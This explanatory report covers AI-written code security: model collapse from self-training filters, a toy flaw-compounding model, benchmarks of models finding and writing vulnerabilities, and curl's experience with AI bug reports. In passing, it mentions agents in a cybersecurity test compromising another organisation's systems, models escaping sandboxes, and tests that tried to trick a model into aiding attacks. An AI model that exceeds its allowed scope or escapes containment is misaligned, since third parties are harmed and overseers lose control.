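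The loop was also harsher than ordinary model development. The models were small, each round built on the already damaged model from the round before, and the main runs added no human-written code. In a separate test, fresh, verified examples made up 5% of each round's data. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% when it trained only on programs that passed the filter and 36% with no filter. That seems to conflict with the benefit Shumailov and colleagues found from keeping 10% of the original text, but the share here was smaller, the task was different and the result comes from a single run.

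### What a filter does to the training data

Song and colleagues describe filtering as a change in proportions. Let p be the share of a certain kind of program in the model's output, and r the chance that the filter accepts a program of that kind. Let Z be the share of all programs that the filter accepts, which is the sum of p × r over every kind. The share of that kind in the next training set, q, is then:

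q = p × r / Z

Suppose 10% of a model's database queries are unsafe, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. The reviewer then accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, or 84%, of all queries. The unsafe share falls by nearly two-thirds, from 10% to 0.03 / 0.84, or 3.6%, in the next training set.

Now suppose the model reviews its own work and likes everything it writes equally, so that r has the same value, κ, for every program. The sum of p × κ over all programs is κ, because the shares add up to 1. The formula becomes:

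q = p × κ / κ = p

Song and colleagues prove that if a self-filter keeps the same share, κ, of every kind of program, the next training set has the same proportions as the unfiltered output, so the filter has no effect. This holds whether κ is 100% or 25%, because discarding three-quarters of the programs at random doesn't change the mixture. The theorem doesn't establish that self-filters must end up in this state.

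The evidence that Qwen2.5-Coder's self-filter stopped working is mixed. By the fifth round, the programs it kept were no more likely to run than unfiltered ones (32.0% against 33.4%), so it had apparently stopped favouring working code. The paper also describes a "rubber-stamp" regime in which the binary filter's acceptance scores rise as the model gets worse. But the filter always kept the top quarter, so its acceptance rate could not rise, and the final HumanEval+ results suggest that its choices still had some value.

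The same formula explains why a compile filter does little for security. The query that pastes in the user's name and the parameterised query are both valid Python, so both pass the filter. That makes r the same for each, and the ratio of unsafe to safe queries does not change. The filter could even favour unsafe code slightly, because a program with extra safety checks has more lines that could contain a syntax error.

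Compilation is also a weak test of whether a program works. Song and colleagues ran 500 of SantaCoder's programs from the compile-filtered loop and reported that 88% to 89% passed a relaxed version of the test, which allowed programs to stop because of a failed import. Only about 12% ran without error. Some of the failed imports may have involved invented packages, though most could have involved real packages that were missing from the test machine.

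An AI reviewer can still be useful. Song and colleagues prove that if its probability of accepting any given program is always within ε of a fixed outside standard's, and the standard accepts at least a share z of the model's output, the training sets they select stay close. The share of flawed programs in the two sets can therefore differ by at most ε/z. If the standard accepts half of all programs and the AI reviewer is never off by more than 5 percentage points, the flaw rates can differ by at most 10 points, which is a loose guarantee when the flaw rate is only 6%. Song and colleagues include security in their definition of good code, but none of their filters or benchmarks measured it.

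### Loops that make models better

Repeated training on a model's own code can also improve the model. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video games, and kept only those that started without errors in the Godot game engine. They added these to 111 reference games, trained a fresh copy of the base model on the combined set, and repeated the process twice. On types of game the model had never trained on, the share that started without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. Three repeats of the full three-round process gave similar results.

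The filter strongly affected the result. Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with a lenient check that accepted 887 of 888 games, close to the rubber stamp in Song and colleagues' theorem. The next model scored 8.6%, no better than before. They kept the same number of games in both cases, so the difference came from which games they kept.

A second experiment, on short programming problems with hidden tests, measured how a filter's mistakes affect training. One round of training raised the model's score by 7.4 percentage points when every accepted answer was correct, 3.6 points when half were, and 1.9 points when a quarter were, so the gain was nearly proportional to the share of accepted answers that were correct. Discarding three-quarters of the correct answers barely reduced the gain, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. If the same holds for security, developers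 can use a strict scanner that rejects a lot of safe code, but every flaw that gets through will reduce the benefit of training.

Zhou and colleagues' loop differed from Song and colleagues' in that it had a stricter filter, kept the reference games and started from the base model in every round, so damage to one model's weights did not pass directly to the next. The lenient check shows that the filter accounted for the first round's gain, but the experiments don't show how much each of the other differences contributed.

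A code model can improve after one round of training on its own unfiltered output. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, fine-tuned six models on their own answers to about 10,000 programming problems without checking whether any were right. All six improved on LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The researchers sampled only from each model's likelier tokens. They argue that this taught the models to avoid unlikely mistakes where only one token is right, while leaving them free to choose where several would work. Such training could also make a model's security habits more consistent, whether it usually writes safe or unsafe code. The study covers only one round, so it doesn't show what more rounds would do.

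Gains from repeated training may not last. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that an outside check can prevent collapse, but predicts that early gains will level off and may reverse unless the check is perfectly reliable. Security scanners fall far short of that. The closest security equivalent of Zhou and colleagues' method is *Secure-Instruct*, which used two scanners to select AI-written training examples, but it also ran for only one round.

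### A toy model of the flaw rate

A simple equation shows what would have to be true for flaws to compound. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

v′ = k × f × [(1 − s) × h + s × v]

Here v is the share of the current model's code that contains a flaw, and v′ is the same share for the next model. The flaw rate of human-written code is h, and s is the share of the corpus that AI wrote, so the square brackets contain the average flaw rate of the raw corpus. The filters let through a share f of the flawed samples and, for simplicity, all of the safe ones, so f is 1 for a filter that ignores security. The amplification in training is k, so if k is 1.5, a corpus with a flaw rate of 10% produces a model with a flaw rate of 15%.

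Suppose h is 6%, roughly what one scanner found in older human-written Python, and the first model has the same rate. Suppose also that AI writes half the corpus (s = 0.5) and that training raises the flaw rate by half (k = 1.5).

| Round | Flaw rate with no security filter (f = 1) | Flaw rate if filters remove half the flaws (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 3.9% |
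| 3 | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| Eventually | 18.0% | 3.6% |

The rate settles where v′ equals v. Solving the equation for that point gives:

v = k × f × (1 − s) × h / (1 − k × f × s)

The long-run flaw rate is 0.045 / 0.25 = 18% without the filter and 0.0225 / 0.625 = 3.6% with it. A filter that removes half the flaws cuts the long-run rate by four-fifths because it acts again in every round.

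The flaw rate settles only if k × f × s is below 1. Each flaw in the current model's code leads to k × f × s flaws in the next model's, so if that number is above 1, each round produces more flaws than the last, just as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) develops this comparison in more detail, with separate rates for models taking in contaminated data and for developers detecting and removing it. In the toy model with k = 1.5 and no filter, the flaw rate settles at 10% if AI writes a fifth of the corpus, 18% if it writes half and 36% if it writes three-fifths. If AI writes two-thirds or more, the rate keeps climbing until the equation no longer applies, since no rate can exceed 100%.

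The product k × f determines whether more AI-written code raises or lowers the flaw rate. If it is 1, the rate settles at the human rate whatever the AI share. If it is below 1, more AI-written code makes the corpus safer, because the models write fewer flaws than people do. At k × f = 0.75, the rate settles at 3.6% when AI writes half the corpus and about 2.3% when it writes four-fifths.

Keeping the old human code offers only limited protection. If AI output grows to 90% of the corpus, the flaw rate settles only if k × f is below about 1.11. The equation treats all AI-written code as the latest model's work. In a real corpus, much of it would come from earlier models, which would slow the change in the flaw rate but not alter the level at which it settles.

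Nobody has measured most of these quantities for a real corpus. Estimates of the human rate range from about 1% to 6%, depending on what counts as a security problem, and the AI share is unknown. The value of f is probably close to 1 for open collections that don't scan for vulnerabilities, and unknown for the leading laboratories.

The result depends most on the amplification k, and the value of 1.5 is invented. k reflects the combined effect of every step between the corpus and the finished model's code, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers who train for security could push it well below 1. Improta and colleagues found about 0.9 security problems per 100 functions from a model whose training data was about 1% insecure, which suggests a k of roughly 0.9. However, that estimate comes from one small model after one round, and some of the model's habits came from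 earlier training. If k were 0.9, half the corpus were AI-written and there were no security filter, a human flaw rate of 6% would lead to a model flaw rate of about 5%, and flaws would not compound.

The repeated revision that Shukla and colleagues studied can't supply k either, because GPT-4o was rewriting the same programs and its weights never changed.

Researchers could measure k by running a training loop like Song and colleagues' with human code kept in the corpus and checking each generation for vulnerabilities. They would need a scanner not used in the filtering, and would need to run real attacks on a sample of the programs to catch what the scanner misses. Comparing a compile filter with a security filter over several runs would show how much of any rise in flaws developers could prevent.

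## Whether later models reason better or worse about security

Nobody has published that experiment, but researchers have tested successive models on three security skills that people often treat as one. The first is writing secure code unprompted, such as using a parameterised query for a login page when the request doesn't mention security. The second is writing it when the request asks for secure code. The third is noticing a query with user input pasted into it while reviewing someone else's program.

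Models have become much better at finding security flaws, but only slightly better at avoiding them when not asked to write secure code. How much asking helps varies widely from one test to another.

### Finding flaws in existing code

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes one of the few studies to repeat a test with newer models. The researchers collected 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that chatbots had written for real developers. They ran scanners on the code, then checked by hand, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. In October 2024, GPT-4o had detection and repair rates of about 50%. In September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found 44 to 46 of the 56 and repaired 42 to 44.

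The test included only flaws that the scanners had found, so it may have been fairly easy. The models also raised false alarms. In one file, they reported several types of vulnerability in a single harmless line that wrote a message to an error log.

Tests in 2026 were much harder. According to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped uncover 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, some up to 20 years old. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

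The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests on the institute's hardest network. GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 before a technical fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test.

Attack tests measure the ability to exploit flaws as well as to find them. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. The gap in finding flaws can be much smaller. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Opus 5 was nearly as good as the more expensive Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but well behind at exploiting them.

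The improvement has continued through the autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that its successor, Mythos 5.2, is better still at finding vulnerabilities. Most of these results come from the companies that make the models, but the Firefox flaws and the British government's tests also suggest that newer models are improving.

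### Writing secure code unasked

Veracode's average pass rate, by contrast, rose only from 55% in July 2025 to 62% in October 2026. A newer model can do worse than an older one from the same company. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 requests for Python programs, covering nine types of weakness, and ran the full set 20 times per model. Two scanners checked the first drafts. The model then revised its program using the scanners' alerts, a review by another model, and advice on the weaknesses involved.

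| Model | Alerts per first draft | First drafts with no alerts | Alerts per program after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 31% | 0.62 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 47% | 0.48 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 35% | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 54% | 0.58 |

Sonnet 5 is newer than Sonnet 4.6, but its first drafts had about a third more alerts. As with Flood's ranking, longer programs could explain the extra alerts, and 26 requests are too few to establish a general decline.

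Revision narrowed the gap between the models considerably. The worst model's first drafts had two and a half times as many alerts as the best model's, but after revision the worst model had a third more than the best. This suggests that the models differ more in what they write by default than in how well they can fix a problem once someone points it out.

### The gap between knowing and doing

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave 50 coding requests to each of five models and checked the resulting 250 programs with their own analysis tool, which flagged 162 of them (64.8%). When they repeated the requests with an added instruction to follow good security practice, the tool flagged 152 of the new programs (60.8%).

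For 90 of the original programs, the tool had also calculated an input that should trigger the flaw. Blain and Noiseux gave each of these programs back to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. One review failed for technical reasons. The models identified the program as vulnerable in 70 of the other 89.

| Model | Flagged, no security instruction | Flagged, with instruction | Own flaws caught in review |
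|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% | 12 of 18 |

Blain and Noiseux conclude that models know about these flaws but don't apply the knowledge when they write code. That may be right, but the review test is weak evidence for it because the tool had marked every program in the test as flawed. A model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. To measure whether the models could tell safe code from unsafe, the test would have needed safe programs and a count of false alarms.

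The four-point improvement is also uncertain because it amounts to only ten programs out of 250. It could be chance, and the true benefit could be twice as large or zero. The paper's summary compares the 79% detection rate with a flaw rate of 55.8%, but the matching flaw rate is 64.8%. The 55.8% comes from a separate test of 500 requests and a partly different set of models.

Another problem is that a flaw the tool counts as proven may not be exploitable in practice. Many of the flaws involve integer overflow, in which a number too large for its storage space wraps round to a small one. Suppose a program reserves memory for n four-byte numbers. If n is just over a billion, the total wraps round to four bytes in 32-bit arithmetic, and the program then writes far beyond the memory it reserved. But most modern computers use 64-bit arithmetic for such sums, so the same line would normally request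 the full four gigabytes. The calculation also doesn't establish that an attacker can choose n. Blain and Noiseux did reproduce six of seven selected flaws in test programs, but they also founded the company behind the tool.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025. The ETH Zurich study, which tested much newer agents, is the best sign that the gap persists. The agents usually recognised the flaws they had copied when asked to review their code, but rarely mentioned them otherwise.

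More detailed instructions can narrow the gap. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, built a system that writes security instructions tailored to one model. It works in three steps:

1. A model writes ordinary Python tasks based on 25 common weaknesses, without mentioning attacks. The system keeps the tasks on which the target model writes code that the scanner Semgrep flags.
2. The system rephrases those tasks over and over, favouring versions that still produce flawed code, to build a larger and more varied set.
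3. The system drafts a set of standing instructions, has the target model attempt the tasks with them, and rewrites the instructions in response to the scanner's complaints. It repeats this many times.

Without the tailored instructions, models wrote flagged code 23% of the time, even when the request asked for secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid. About 13% of answers were flagged but passed their tests, so ordinary testing would have missed them. The tailored instructions cut the rate of flagged code by up to 48% and barely changed the share of programs that passed their tests. They also helped on 203 tasks that the system had never used, taken from real developers' sessions with coding agents.

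The researchers selected tasks that cause trouble, so the 23% isn't the flaw rate for everyday tasks. The 48% is the best result among several models, and it may overstate the gain because Semgrep both guided the instructions and scored the outcome. When Blain and Noiseux ran Semgrep on 163 Python programs, it flagged 14, while their own tool flagged 82. Even if many of those 82 were false alarms, a model could pass Semgrep's checks and still write a lot of insecure code.

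The results also seem to conflict with Flood's, in which advice with examples of secure and insecure code raised scores by only 1.5 percentage points. SecureForge may work better because it draws its advice from the target model's own mistakes. For the same reason, instructions written for one model may not suit the next. Einstein and colleagues say repeating the process costs $150 per model, but their token count and price come to $750. Either amount is trivial for a company that sells a coding tool.

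### Why writing has improved less than finding

One explanation is that models learn insecure habits from their training corpus. Blain and Noiseux point out that most C code online doesn't guard against overflow when it reserves memory, and that their security instruction had almost no effect on this kind of flaw. A model that has seen the unguarded line thousands of times will tend to write it again. The same corpus contains security advisories and articles that explain why the line is dangerous, and a request for a review makes that material more relevant. The corpus can therefore explain why models write the flaw and why they can recognise it, but not why they still write it when so much else about them has improved.

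Reinforcement learning is a better explanation for the different rates of progress. Developers can easily reward a model for finding certain flaws because a computer can check the result. Anthropic, for example, regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades them by the worst crash they can cause. Writing secure code is harder to reward because a developer would have to rule out every possible attack, while checking whether the code works is much easier.

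A result from Endor Labs fits this explanation. Its benchmark requires an agent to fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking the code. Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, passed the functional tests 59.8% of the time but the security tests only 19.0%. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked some security work, which may have lowered its score. Endor Labs also sells security products. The leading companies don't publish enough about their rewards for outsiders to test the explanation properly.

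Part of the difference may come from how the tests work. A model that looks for flaws can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If it has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of finding it in ten attempts. A model that writes a program has to get every risky passage right. If it has an independent 90% chance of handling each of ten passages safely, only 35% of its programs (0.9¹⁰) will be free of flaws. Comparing these results could suggest that the model is excellent at finding flaws and poor at avoiding them, even though it succeeds in 90% of the passages it writes and only 30% of its searches.

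Tests of code writing also have limits. Veracode's tasks, for example, leave out context, which could slow the rise in the average score but can't explain why tailored instructions help so much on other tests. SecureForge doesn't change a model's weights, so any real improvement it brings must come from ability the model already had. Either habits learned from the training corpus or rewards for working code could leave that ability unused. To separate their effects, a developer would have to keep the corpus the same and add a reward for secure code.

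### Why better models don't clear the training data

The rising scores do not rule out harm from insecure code in the training corpus, because a new model usually differs from the last in its size, data, fine-tuning and rewards all at once. Suppose better training methods raise a model's pass rate by 12 percentage points and a more flawed corpus lowers it by 5. Observers would see a rise of 7 points, the same as if the methods had added 7 and the corpus had no effect.

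No published comparison isolates how the security of AI-written training code affects later models. A developer would have to train two models the same way on equal amounts of data, varying only how secure the AI-written code was. The filtering experiment by Improta and colleagues comes closest, but it used code written almost entirely by people.

A model's skill at finding flaws is particularly poor evidence of how secure its training code was. The model may learn to recognise flaws from the many examples of insecure code shown alongside the fix, so training on more flawed code could make it better at reviewing code but worse at writing secure code. Developers may also teach most of the reviewing skill after pretraining.

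For the same reason, Sonnet 5's weaker first drafts and the slow rise in Veracode's average don't show that AI-written code has damaged the corpus. The scores do count against the stronger claim that the feedback loop outweighs everything else developers do. If it did, models should be getting worse at security overall, and they aren't.

### Whether better models can clean up existing software

Models' skill at finding flaws won't by itself remove those flaws from the software that later AI systems use. Someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that doesn't cause new problems, publish it and get people to install it. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* describes patching as a bigger bottleneck for the industry than discovery.

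AI-written repairs are useful but unreliable. In Surikov's experiment, 15% to 22% of revisions introduced a type of problem that the first draft didn't have. Opus 4.8 gained least when it worked without the scanners' alerts, reducing its average from 0.82 to 0.75 alerts per program. It added 67 new problems across 260 programs, or about 0.26 each, so it must have removed about 0.33 each, roughly five for every four it added. More than half of its first drafts had no alerts, so revising them could raise the count but not lower it. A company would get better results by asking for repairs only where it has confirmed a flaw, and by scanning the code again afterwards.

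Nobody has counted AI's confirmed fixes and AI's new flaws on the same basis. Mythos Preview helped find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox alone, while Georgia Tech's tracker linked only 78 published vulnerabilities to AI tools in almost 11 months. These numbers seem to support the optimistic view, but the tracker misses most cases, by its founder's estimate, and the two counts cover different kinds of software. Researchers use the best models to search famous projects such as Firefox, whose older flaws come from human-written code. Much AI-written code sits in small or private programs that nobody has searched this way.

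Attackers can use the same skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still did not refuse about one in twelve requests, though OpenAI has other safeguards in addition to the model's refusals. Attacks can also happen without a malicious user. OpenAI's report refers to an incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised another organisation's systems.

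Defenders have a head start because OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' most advanced cybersecurity abilities to approved users. Defenders can also search their own code before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it. But an attacker may need only one important flaw that defenders haven't fixed. Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was, which puts anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger. The benefit for later AI systems therefore depends on how quickly their owners update, and the record of Dependabot's proposals suggests that many will be slow.

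### How AI reports affected curl

The curl project shows what happens when vulnerabilities become easy to find. Curl is free software for transferring data. Operating systems, containers and package managers use it, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, so many AI systems probably depend on it too. A small team maintains curl, and the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about the reports it receives.

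The early problem was false reports. From 2019, curl paid people who found real vulnerabilities, and it had rewarded 81 reports by mid-2025. Chatbots then made it easy to submit convincing but false reports. Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. The slides for a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), include an example with a function that didn't exist, a crash that didn't happen and an invented debugging session. The project stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026.

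Accurate reports have replaced false ones as the main burden, and they arrive in far greater numbers. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says false reports have practically disappeared since the spring. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. By late October, there was a stretch with about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

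Each report takes hours or days to assess, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. At an average of three hours each, ten reports a day would occupy nearly four people full time. Accurate reports can take longer than false ones because the reader has to work out whether a real mistake is also a security risk.

That judgement is where the models are weakest. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

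- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The service had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, but a real vulnerability in only 11%. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the gap. Some of the proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Nearly two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open. Stenberg notes that these were mostly theoretical problems no user had encountered, and suggests curl may leave the programme if later reports are as trivial.

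The project has still become more secure. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that its October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, at least one of which was serious enough for the team to bring the release forward. But nobody knows how many remain. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that tools from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) recounts that AISLE then ran its own system, which produced 29 reports within a day and led to six confirmed vulnerabilities. AISLE has an interest in telling this story, but Stenberg's posts support the main facts. A clean result from an AI scanner, like one from an older scanner, does not guarantee that no vulnerabilities remain.

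Because of the volume of reports, the curl team has also asked people since 26 October to report minor and medium vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a survival strategy for maintainers who are close to their limit. Attackers can read about these flaws before a fix is ready. The team accepts that risk only for less serious flaws, which make up more than 90% of the reports.

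A project with one unpaid maintainer would probably cope much worse than curl, which has an experienced team and paying customers. Money could help, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. For a project like curl, paying people to assess reports and write fixes would do more good than paying for another scan.
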